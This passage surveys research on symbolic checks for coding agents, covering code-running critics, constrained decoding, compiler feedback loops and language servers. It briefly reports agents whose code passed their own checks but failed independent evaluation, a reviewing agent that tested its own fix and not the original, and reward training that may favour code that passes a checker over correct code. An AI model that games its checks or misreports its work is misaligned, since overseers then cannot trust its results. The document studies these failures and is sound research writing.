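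The critic could run code, which seems to have mattered a great deal. In one task, the agent wrote a pattern to find dates in log files, tested it and declared success. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. In another, the agent translated a program from the old business language COBOL to Python, and its own comparisons passed. The critic tested a subtraction that went below zero and found a minus sign where COBOL would have written none. In both cases a model thought of the test, but running the program established the failure, so the experiment can't show how well a purely neural reviewer would have done.

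Further review helped less. On the command-line tasks, one critic brought accuracy to 62.7%, four critics to 65.8%, and four rounds with one critic to 66.1%.

Giving a model tools doesn't ensure that it reviews code carefully. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy ones, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18%. In 168 cases it ran only its own fixed version of the program, and it ran the original as given only once. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes errors in the other direction, where agents wrote engineering simulations that passed the agents' own checks but failed an independent evaluation.

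### Let the model propose and a checker decide

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that something outside the model should make the final decision. In their LLM-Modulo framework, the model proposes a plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible at its point in the plan. Soft critics judge things like style, and may be language models themselves. A controller turns the criticisms into a new prompt, which can be as short as "No, try again" or list every fault. The loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

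Any guarantee therefore comes from the critics, but the system still depends on the model to return anything at all. In Blocks World, a classic puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems. With a program called VAL checking its plans, it solved 82% within 15 rounds. Disguising the names of the actions and objects reduced that to about 10% because the model could no longer suggest plausible plans, though the few plans the system returned were still valid.

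Exact solvers exist for planning puzzles and often need far less compute than a language model, so one could reasonably ask why anyone would use a model for them. Programming has no such solver, and Kambhampati and colleagues note that automated programming has stuck to loops of this kind. A coding agent that revises its code until its tests pass is a simple example. Kambhampati and colleagues also count unit tests as hard critics, but unit tests guarantee correct behavior only on the tested inputs.

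Kong, Zhang and Liu make a more limited claim in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They argue for symbolic integration where the constraints are hard, so that any violation makes the answer wrong, and where checking takes fairly little computation. In Sudoku, their example, checking a completed grid means looking for repeats in 27 rows, columns and boxes, whereas finding a solution may require an enormous search. Neural solvers do well on puzzles like those in their training data, but on unfamiliar ones they still break the rules, sometimes with high confidence.

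The argument applies easily to grammar and type rules, which meet both conditions. It applies less well to the rest of programming, because no set of rules defines a correct online shop as completely as the rules of Sudoku define a correct solution. Proving a whole program correct does involve hard constraints once somebody has written the specification, but it still usually takes a lot of effort.

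### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for relying on better models. Sutton describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes the system. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human strategy. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same about twenty years later, and statistical methods won in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton advises building in only methods that improve with more computation, which he identifies as search and learning.

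If this argument holds for code, hand-written analysers and elaborate rules will help today's agents but hold back later ones. Every rule takes expert time to write, covers only the cases its author foresaw, and may block a good but unusual solution. Sutton still held this view in 2025, when he said that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. In the same article, LeCun calls neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

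The article's counterexample is Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowed moves. I think Sutton's own examples provide a better answer. A program that learns Go by playing itself needs the exact rules and a reliable way to decide who won, but those rules don't tell it how to play well. A compiler is more like the rules of Go than like an expert's advice on strategy, and generating programs until one passes a check is a form of search. The bitter lesson is a stronger argument against a checker that enforces how code should look than against one that tests whether it works.

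### Training on checked rewards

Learning at scale may also reduce the need for checks when the agent is in use. A developer can have a model write many programs for the same task, score each with a compiler, a test suite or a proof checker, and adjust the model so that high-scoring programs become more likely. After enough rounds, the model may have learned many of the rules. The check would still be essential during training, but the finished agent would seldom fail it.

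Some evidence suggests that this kind of training changes how a model behaves. Sinha and colleagues suggest it as one reason the reasoning models in their experiment stopped repeating earlier mistakes, since rewarding success makes a model less inclined to merely continue the text so far. They also offer an alternative explanation, that these models start each turn afresh because their old reasoning is no longer in the input. The experiment tested sums, so it is only indirect evidence about code. Despite their doubts about models, Kambhampati and colleagues expect plans that have passed checks by outside critics to make better training data.

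How much this weakens the case for checks depends on how correct the code must be. The table above is a fair guide for mostly correct code. If training raised a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.99% per step, a check on a 100-step task would add about one percentage point to the success rate instead of more than fifty, and someone in a hurry could reasonably skip it. Training still doesn't guarantee correct code, and a model learns whatever the reward measures. If no test includes a list of only negative numbers, a `largest` function that starts its running maximum at 0 gets the full reward, and training makes that mistake more likely to persist.

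A quick check is worth keeping as long as it catches anything. Running a type checker takes seconds, so little is lost even if it never finds an error. The argument that better training will make checks unnecessary is stronger for checks that take a lot of work, such as proofs, and for those that raise many false alarms.

### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neurosymbolic. In April 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, called Claude Code neurosymbolic. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to leaked source code, in particular a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. This is ordinary if-then programming, which Marcus regards as classical symbolic AI. He argues that Anthropic used it because a language model alone is too erratic, and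 that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

Critics had objected to a similar claim in an online discussion of *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an earlier article by Marcus. One commenter joked that if a Python interpreter counts as a victory for his side, the big AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. These critics don't see a language model's use of tools as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. Another participant thought the article had a fair point, since leaders in the field had dismissed the need for such additions. Marcus says he has argued for combining the two approaches for 25 years, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he describes the combination as a starting point, not a panacea.

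The term "neurosymbolic" is loose enough for both sides to claim. Marcus himself told Scientific American that neurosymbolic AI covers "a very large universe". Kambhampati and colleagues are stricter and call the term an "undeserved badge" for systems in which a model merely translates a problem for a separate solver.

If any conventional code around a model makes an agent neurosymbolic, then every coding agent is neurosymbolic, since they all have a harness. The answer to whether agents need symbolic components would then be trivially yes, which wouldn't help anyone choose between a type checker and a prover. This definition would also count symbolic rules that have nothing to do with whether the generated code is correct. For example, Scientific American reported that the leaked source appears to scan users' messages for signs of frustration, such as "this sucks".

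A narrower definition requires the symbolic part to constrain or check what the network proposes. Claude Code meets this definition when its harness blocks a forbidden command or runs a compiler on the new code. Researchers can then test whether the symbolic part helps by giving the same model the same tasks with and without a particular check.

Marcus's claim about why Claude Code succeeds also needs a comparison of that sort, which a list of branch points doesn't provide. The wide differences between harnesses in Zhao and colleagues' audit suggest that harnesses matter. But the disguised Blocks World puzzles show that even a perfect checker can do little when the model generates no good candidates.

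## Can programming rules be enforced while the model writes?

Constrained decoding blocks rule-breaking tokens as the model writes, whereas a checker that runs only on finished drafts cannot help if the model never writes a good one. Constrained decoding requires software that can determine whether an unfinished program can still be completed into a valid one.

### Draw, test, redraw

In the mathematical sense, a programming language is the set of all its valid programs. Its prefix language is the set of all strings that some further text would turn into a valid program. For a language L:

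Lᵖ = {s : some string s′ exists such that s followed by s′ is in L}

In Python, `best = numbers[0` is not a valid program, but it belongs to the prefix language because adding a closing bracket would make it valid. `best = )` does not belong because nothing written after it could make it valid.

A completion engine is software that decides whether a string is in the prefix language. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, add one to ordinary sampling like this:

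1. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
2. The software draws one token.
3. The completion engine tests the program so far with that token added. If it passes, the software keeps the token and goes back to step 1.
4. If it fails, the software sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to one, and goes back to step 2.

The model can also produce a token that ends the text, which the software accepts only when the program is complete and valid, so any program that the loop finishes is valid. A valid next token always exists, because the text so far is the start of some valid program and the model's vocabulary includes all the common single characters. However, the loop isn't guaranteed to finish.

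Redrawing takes little compute because the model doesn't have to run again. With Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Earlier systems tested every token in the vocabulary at every step and then drew from the valid ones. This gives the same probabilities but is far slower when each test is complicated. When Mündler and colleagues tried it with their engine, every task ran past a five-minute limit.

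### Why a grammar is not enough

Most early work on constrained decoding enforced only grammar, which software can check quickly on unfinished text. But few of the errors that stop generated code from compiling are grammar, or syntax, errors. Mündler and colleagues examined code that six open-weight models wrote in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, and found that 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

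They illustrate the difference with an unfinished function that should report whether a piece of text is a whole number:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` holds a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. Only one of these five continuations can lead to a program that compiles.

| Next text | Allowed by the grammar? | Allowed by the types? | Reason |
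|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | No | No | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
| `ber` | Yes | No | No variable called `number` exists |
| `()` | Yes | No | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Yes | No | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Yes | Yes | It turns the number into a string |

Without the type constraint, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile.

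An ordinary type checker can't serve as the completion engine, because it checks unfinished code as if it were complete. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `1 + myString`. In a language that adds only numbers, this is a type error, but `1 + myString.length` is fine because a string's length is a number. So the engine can't reject `myString` until the model has written what follows.

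### Finding a route from a number to a string

Mündler and colleagues built their engine as a prefix automaton, a machine that reads the program one character at a time and moves from state to state. Each state records the machine's position in the program and the types of the variables and expressions. The machine can move on the next character only if some valid program continues with it. When it can't move, the text is no longer in the prefix language.

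After `parseInt(num`, the state records that a value of type `number` has just appeared where the function needs a `string`. The engine must now determine whether any further text could turn one into the other. It searches a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations:

1. From `number`, the member `toString` leads to `() => string`, the type of a function that takes no input and returns a string.
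2. Calling that function leads to `string`, which is the goal.

The engine therefore allows `.toString`. The search shows only that a route exists, and the model still selects from the remaining options. Here CodeLlama wrote `.toString()` and finished the function correctly.

The graph is infinite, because a function can return a function that returns another function, and so on. To guarantee that the search stops, the engine skips types more complicated than both the start and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type it hasn't reached yet. Any route it finds is valid, but skipping types can make it miss others, so it occasionally blocks valid code.

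A bigger source of wrongly blocked code is that the engine covers only part of TypeScript. It doesn't support user-defined classes or types, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. Even this partial engine took 11,249 lines of Python. The official TypeScript compiler, which has more than 427,000 lines, can't replace it because it was built for complete programs. Supporting another language would take more manual work, although Mündler and colleagues expect many parts to carry over.

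### Gains on drafts that failed to compile

The experiments used models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short exercises. The models either wrote functions from a description or translated them from Python. On average, the type constraint removed 75% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect grammar constraint would have removed 9% and 5%.

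Functional correctness rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% on average, depending on the task and the benchmark. These are relative gains. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% when writing HumanEval functions. Most drafts already compiled, so the constraint could fix only a few, and a program that compiles because of the constraint can still be wrong. One model, asked for a number's largest divisor, wrote a loop that returned nothing for negative inputs. The constraint forced it to add another statement, and it added `return 1`, though any number would have satisfied the type rule.

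The gain was largest for repair, where the model had to rewrite a program that had failed to compile, using the compiler's error message. The share of correct programs rose by 37% on average, partly because it started low. With Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, the share rose from 11.6% to 20.9%. Constrained decoding took 39% longer than ordinary decoding on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP, though Mündler and colleagues had not optimised their code for speed.

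In this experiment, each model first wrote its program without any constraint, because the engine didn't support all of TypeScript. If the draft compiled, it was kept, and if it didn't, the model tried again with the constraint on. A draft that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so the second attempt could raise the score but never lower it. The experiment could therefore measure how much the constraint helps after a failed draft, but not whether it would harm programs that compile without it. The constrained side also got an extra attempt, which may explain part of the gain.

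### The same engine, switched on from the start

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, used the same engine and the same six models but applied the constraint from the first token of every program. They ran each setting ten times at three temperatures, producing about 104,000 programs. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token.

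Unconstrained generation solved more tasks than constrained generation in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. With Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, 82.3% of the unconstrained programs were correct, compared with 72.3% of the constrained ones.

The constraint did help weaker models write code that compiles. With CodeLlama 34B at temperature 1, the share of programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the share that were correct did not rise. With Qwen2.5 32B at temperature 0.1, even the share that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%. Some constrained runs did not finish within the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, which left incomplete programs that seldom compile.

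The main cause is that the engine rejects valid programs. One HumanEval task asks for the number of even and odd palindromes up to a given number. In an unconstrained run, Gemma 2 2B wrote a sensible solution that called a function named `isPalindrome` before defining it. TypeScript allows this, but the engine does not, because the function has not been defined when the engine reaches the call. In the constrained run, the model wrote `is` and then had to complete the name of an existing function. It wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number", and later defined a helper called `isN` that it never used. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated the same text until it ran out of time.

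Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the engine would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%. Biagiola and colleagues also calculated the probability each model assigned to its finished texts. At temperature 0.1, constrained programs were clearly less probable than unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks, averaged over the models. For Gemma 2 2B, text from runs that hit a limit was especially improbable, while tasks that both methods solved showed almost no difference. Language models learn from ordinary code, so once the engine has forced one to write something no programmer would write, its training does little to help it recover.

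Unfinished runs explain only part of the gap in correctness. With Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, at most 3.5% of the constrained runs hit a limit, but the gap was ten points. Engine crashes caused some of the rest, and finished programs that were wrong, like the palindrome counter, presumably caused some too.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested all six models on HumanEval at temperature 1, so their scores are comparable. The 2025 columns come from Mündler and colleagues and the 2026 columns from Biagiola and colleagues.

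| Model | 2025: no constraint | 2025: failed drafts redone with constraint | 2026: no constraint | 2026: constraint from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 28.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 61.8% |
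| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 40.8% | 39.4% |

The unconstrained scores differ by less than three points for every model, so the models, the tasks, the temperature and the larger number of runs in 2026 can't explain the disagreement. The difference is in which programs the engine acts on. An engine that rejects nearly a quarter of a model's good programs does real damage when it acts on every program, but not when it acts only on drafts that have already failed.

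Mündler and colleagues said their procedure imitates an engine that supports all of TypeScript. This is fair, because such an engine would leave every valid draft unchanged. But nobody has built that engine, and Biagiola and colleagues measured the one that exists. With today's engines, it makes sense to let the model write freely, compile the result, and use the constraint only if compilation fails.

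Nagy and colleagues also ran the 2025 engine on 72 MBPP exercises, with three small models at five temperatures. By their counts, 96% of the programs written with it compiled, compared with 72% without a constraint. They had chosen exercises that a model could solve with a small part of TypeScript, which favours a partial engine, and they didn't measure whether the programs were correct. A partial checker can also do harm. When they enforced only a grammar that covered this small part of the language, 60% of the programs compiled, fewer than with no constraint. They think the grammar blocked many programs that would have compiled.

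### Training the model to fit the checker

If a checker often rejects a model's code, one can change either the model or the checker. Biagiola and colleagues first changed the models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They trained each model on the tasks where the engine had accepted fewer than a tenth of that model's programs, and rewarded it for every program the engine accepted.

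After training, the engine accepted 92% of what the models wrote without constraints on HumanEval, up from 72%, and far fewer constrained runs hit a limit. With Qwen2.5 32B, the constrained score rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the unconstrained 82.0%. With Gemma 2 2B, both methods scored about 32%, but mainly because the unconstrained score had fallen from 35.7%. Any program that passed the type check earned the same reward, whether or not it was correct, so the model may have learned to write acceptable code at the expense of correct code. Constrained generation never beat unconstrained generation, and the gains from training might be smaller on new tasks, because Biagiola and colleagues evaluated the models on full benchmarks that included the training tasks.

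### A checker that accepts every valid file

Biagiola and colleagues switched from TypeScript to TOML, a simple configuration file format, to test the effect of a complete checker. TOML's grammar is small enough to enforce in full. Each of the 100 tasks described a document that the model had to produce exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
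| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

In relative terms, the complete grammar improved the smallest model's score by 54% and the 32B model's by 2.5%. It made no difference to the 80B model, which almost never made syntax errors in the runs it finished. These results are encouraging for small models, but a TOML file contains no functions or loops, so the results are weak evidence about the harder job of enforcing TypeScript's types.

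The last column shows how sensitive models can be to a tiny gap in the checker. In TOML, `port = 80` and `port= 80` mean the same thing, but when the checker forbade the first form, the 80B model's score fell by 97% and most of its runs hit the time limit. Forbidding comments harmed none of the models. The damage seems to depend on how strongly a model expects the blocked text, even if that text is trivial to a computer.

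*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that accuracy can drop significantly when a constraint doesn't line up with a model's tokens. For example, many models have a single token for a space followed by an equals sign. If the checker blocks that token, the model has to write the line using tokens it has rarely seen together. This is a possible explanation for what Biagiola and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

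### Distorted odds, even with a perfect checker

A checker that accepts every valid program can still change which ones the model tends to write. Ideally, it would leave their relative odds alone. If the model gives one valid program twice the probability of another, the constrained version should too. *AdapTrack* (2025) writes this requirement for any two valid programs s and s′ as

P(s | constraint) / P(s′ | constraint) = P(s) / P(s′)

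Blocking invalid tokens one at a time can distort the probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, where any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so if the model gives every string the same probability, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. But both digits are allowed at the start, so the first digit is 0 half the time, and the checker then allows only zeros. As a result, 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

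Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed how to correct this. The software multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, left to itself, would go on to finish with something valid. In the example, this chance is 1/16 after a 0, because all four remaining digits must be zeros, and 1 after a 1:

- Start with 0: 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32
- Start with 1: 1/2 × 1 = 16/32

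Rescaled to sum to one, these become 1/17 and 16/17, as they should.

For real programs, nobody knows these chances in advance. Park and colleagues' method estimates them from earlier samples, and its outputs were often more probable under the model than those of ordinary constrained decoding. But according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the estimates can need thousands of samples before they start to converge. An agent that writes a function once can't generate that many samples first.

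The same problem occurs in code. In one of Nagy and colleagues' runs, a model declared a variable as a constant and tried to change it a few lines later. A type constraint would allow the declaration, which is legal, and block the change. By then the model is partway through an approach that can't work. According to Nagy and colleagues, at best it then fills the space with harmless text such as comments, and at worst it produces deeply nested arithmetic until the checker times out. Park and colleagues' correction would have made the constant declaration less likely, because few of the model's likely continuations after it were valid.

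Other remedies need less computation. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) has the model write a draft without the constraint, then write the final version under the constraint with the draft in view. The draft makes the required format more probable, so the constraint has less to change. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the constraint in place. It did this with a one-billion-parameter model on language-processing tasks, and on two of them it beat sampling methods that generate ten candidates, while generating only one. Neither result shows how much distortion matters for programs. In the TOML experiment, the complete grammar did no harm to any model, so the effect was evidently small in that simple setting.

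### Rules beyond types

Type safety is a general rule of the language, and the faulty `largest` function satisfies it. Several newer systems are designed to enforce more. *ChopChop* lets a user write rules about a program's structure, then checks whether any completion could satisfy them. Suppose the model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written `1+2` so far. The system blocks `+`, because that would leave 2, an even number, in the sum. It allows another `2`, because the model could still write `1+221`.

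Nagy and colleagues used the system to enforce a much more useful rule, that a rewritten program must be equivalent to the original. They gave three small models ten rewriting tasks in a toy language, at five temperatures. When the prompt clearly marked off the code, the unconstrained models each produced an equivalent program in at most 13 of 50 attempts, and the constrained models in 38 to 45. With only a grammar constraint, CodeLlama 7B left out the first `start` when rewriting `start + (end - start) * scale`. The equivalence rule would have kept it from stopping at that answer. This comes close to enforcing functional correctness, but it requires a correct program to compare with, which someone asking an agent for a new feature doesn't have.

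*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) targets errors that crash C programs: division by zero, use of a variable before it has a value, and access through a null pointer, which points to nothing. The system turns the unfinished program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for a proof or a counterexample. In one sorting function, the model could read from the array `arr` only because an earlier line, `assert(arr)`, had established that `arr` was not null. When Maghera and colleagues removed that line, the system stopped the model from writing the opening bracket of `arr[`.

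The difficulty is that between 22% and 25% of the solver's queries hit a five-second limit, often because the model was partway through an expression and the solver had to consider every way to finish it. The system accepted those tokens provisionally and left later queries to check them, but if a later query found an error, it couldn't go back and replace the token responsible. Maghera and colleagues suggest checking at the end of each statement, when the solver has fewer possibilities to consider. Their experiment used one older model, CodeLlama 13B, and measured the solver's speed, not how many of the programs worked.

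Other projects have narrower targets. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes, to prevent it from inventing them. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) enforces context-dependent rules in a language based on Lua. All of them have to check a program before it is complete, which *Projectional Decoding* (2026) lists among the field's open challenges.

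### Who can use it

Constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which anyone running an open-weight model has. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly return only the finished text, as Mündler and colleagues noted, so their customers can't add a completion engine. The companies could add one themselves, and some already enforce simple formats this way.

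Current products offer part of what a coding agent would need. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, describes tools whose inputs follow a fixed data format and others that take free-form text. A thread on the company's forum, *Custom Lark tool outputs are not guaranteed to conform to the CFG*, discusses grammars that users can supply for GPT-5's tool calls. But a grammar of this kind can't express a type system, so it wouldn't prevent the type errors that were 94% of the compilation errors in the TypeScript experiments.

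None of these experiments tested a frontier model writing ordinary software. The largest model that wrote TypeScript had 34 billion parameters, and the six models that Biagiola and colleagues tested on TypeScript in 2026 all dated from 2024 or earlier. Each task was to write a single function. The experiments could not use benchmarks built from real repositories, such as SWE-bench, because the engines don't support classes or general imports, which real projects use constantly.

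Type constraints probably help today's best models only a little in popular languages, where the 2026 audits found that few failures came from broken builds. Mündler and colleagues argued that strong models still needed help with harder languages. They cited an evaluation of difficult tasks in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory, in which 18% of the programs from OpenAI's o1-mini and 27% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to compile. In OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer in training data, the failure rate was 40% to 60% for every model. Those models are old now, and current ones may do far better. Type constraints are most likely to help a frontier model, if they help at all, in rare and strict languages, but each language would need its own engine, and each already has a compiler that can check a finished draft.

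## What do compilers and static analysers add when the agent can retry?

A coding agent can run an ordinary compiler, type checker or linter (a static analyser that looks for suspicious patterns and style violations) on a finished draft without access to the model's probabilities. The model then revises the code in response to the error messages until the checks pass or the agent runs out of attempts, tokens or time.

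### One type error through the loop

Suppose a model had finished the `is_int` function from the constrained decoding experiments with the type error still in it:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num, 10) === num;
}
```

The TypeScript compiler rejects this draft because `parseInt` needs a `string` but receives a `number`. It reports the error with its line and column. The harness appends this report to the prompt, and the model tries again. The model might convert the number with `num.toString()`, as constrained decoding did, or replace `parseInt` with `num % 1 === 0`, which tests whether dividing by one leaves a remainder. Constrained decoding couldn't have made the second change because the model had already written `parseInt(num` and the software never deletes accepted text.

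Both new versions compile, so the loop ends, but both mishandle the empty string. JavaScript converts it to the number 0, so `is_int("")` returns true. Retrying against the compiler will not fix this, because true is a valid value for the function's declared return type, Boolean.

Unlike blocking a token, retrying requires at least one more call to the model. But it works with any model, including those sold only as a service. It also uses the official compiler, which supports the whole language, so it avoids the TypeScript completion engine's main fault of rejecting many valid programs.

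### More programs compile, but few more are right

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, tested the loop with a compiler as the only tool. They gave 16 open-weight models 699 small C programming tasks. Each model first had one attempt at each task. In a separate run, it had up to five attempts per task and received its code and the compiler's message after each failure. The effect varied between models, as the results for five of them show.

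| Model | Compiled with one attempt | Compiled with up to five attempts and error messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.9% | 38.2% |
| Code Llama 7B | 48.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.0% | 99.9% |

Llama 3.3, the strongest model, needed only about 7% more attempts than tasks in its run with the compiler. It succeeded at the first attempt on 656 tasks and at the second on another 40. The huge gain for Qwen 3 4B is less impressive than it looks, because many of its first answers were probably not C programs at all. They had little text in common with its second answers.

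Kjellberg and colleagues also read the programs for three of the tasks. Wrong solutions fell from 26 of 48 to 14, but correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. Most of the drop in wrong solutions was matched by a rise in partly correct ones. Three tasks are too few to measure the effect on correctness. The comparison runs also allowed only one attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the messages.

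The wording of the error messages seems to matter. On the tasks that improved most, errors such as calls to undefined functions fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%, but answers in the wrong programming language fell by only 44%. A C compiler given a Python program reports syntax errors, which are accurate but don't reveal that the program is in the wrong language. Wang and colleagues complain more broadly that toolmakers designed compilers and debuggers for people and hide intermediate steps that an agent might need to trace a failure.

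*Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (Blyth, Licorish and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 470 Python tasks with feedback from the linter Pylint and the security scanner Bandit. In each of up to ten rounds, the model saw its program with some of the flagged lines marked. When it saw all the flagged lines at once, the share of programs that broke naming or layout conventions fell from 84% to 12%, and the share with reliability warnings fell from 55% to 11%. The share that passed the tests rose only from 38% to 48%. The analysers may have contributed little to that gain, because the model also saw details of its failed tests.

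The same tools guided the revisions and graded most of the results, which can make a loop look better than it is. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 73 Python tasks whose solutions tend to trigger alerts. Analyser feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons, but only two showed a significant gain when a separate judge assessed whether the programs were secure.

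### Is the analyser or the retry responsible?

Lunghi and colleagues included a control that few such studies have, Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code without an analyser. They compared it with FDSP, which has the model propose several fixes for each analyser report, and with their own method, Steering, which runs the analyser after every line. If a line triggers an alert, the harness deletes that line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. Steering works on larger units than blocking tokens does and smaller ones than redoing a whole draft, and it doesn't need access to token probabilities.

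The results below are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on the same 73 tasks. A program counts as good if a language model judged it both working and secure.

| Method | Uses an analyser? | Good programs | Output tokens, relative to one plain draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain draft | No | 52.5% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | No | 63.5% | 18.3 |
| Steering | Yes | 64.4% | 1.7 |
| FDSP | Yes | 66.2% | 9.8 |

The model could make most of the improvement without an analyser, but it needed much less computation with one, apparently because the analyser's output showed where to look and so saved rounds of self-criticism. None of the methods significantly helped the two older Qwen2.5 models, which often broke the program when a fix required restructuring the code.

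Token counts leave out the time spent running the analyser. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash writes a plain draft in one to three seconds, so running an analyser after every line took longer than the writing. Steering took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long as a plain draft. With a fast model, it may be better to check once per edit.

No published experiment appears to compare frontier agents doing ordinary repository work with and without a compiler. Kjellberg and colleagues used small and medium-sized models, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Lunghi and colleagues set short, single-file tasks. Such an experiment would be awkward to run because an agent with a command line can start the compiler itself. The 2026 audits found a low rate of build failures, but this may be partly because they examined finished code that the agents had already had the chance to compile.

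### Language servers

A language server is a program that analyses a codebase in the background. It can find a function's definition, list everything that uses the function, and report errors as a programmer types. *LSPRAG (2025)* explains that Microsoft introduced a standard protocol for these servers so that toolmakers need not rebuild the same features for every combination of editor and language.

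An agent's harness can request those error reports after each edit, which is useful because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that agents seldom run checks unprompted. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes a harness that collects the reports automatically, ranks them, removes duplicates and limits how many reach the model, per file and in total. Without a limit, the hundreds of errors that one renamed type can cause would use up much of the model's context. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes using the same reports in training, to reward individual steps instead of only the final result.

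The agent can also use the language server to navigate the code, but the benefit is less clear. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026) compared a language server with plain text search. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to a function, all the calls it reported with the server were real, compared with 76% with text search. It missed about a third of the calls with either method, and used 19% more tokens with the server.

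On six tasks that involved renaming a function across several files, text search succeeded every time. The language server succeeded 67% of the time, or 83% when it returned the relevant lines of code as well as their locations. In one task it missed a mention of the old name in a comment, because a comment isn't a use of the function. Xu also found that a server that had not yet loaded the project returned one reference where there were 14, with no warning that the list was incomplete. These experiments were small and used small libraries, but they show that an agent shouldn't assume a language server's results are complete just because the server parses the code.

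### Typed and untyped languages

If error messages help agents, agents might work better in languages that check types before a program runs. Sceptics reply that type annotations take extra tokens and that good models make few type errors. In March 2026, Endoh tested this in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* by asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build a tiny version of Git, the version-control program, 20 times in each of 15 set-ups. Two pairs of set-ups differ mainly in whether the agent had to add types and satisfy a type checker.

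| Set-up | Average time | Average cost | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75 seconds | $0.38 | 235 |
| Python with the type checker mypy | 125 seconds | $0.57 | 326 |
| Ruby | 73 seconds | $0.36 | 219 |
| Ruby with the type checker Steep | 187 seconds | $0.84 | 304 |

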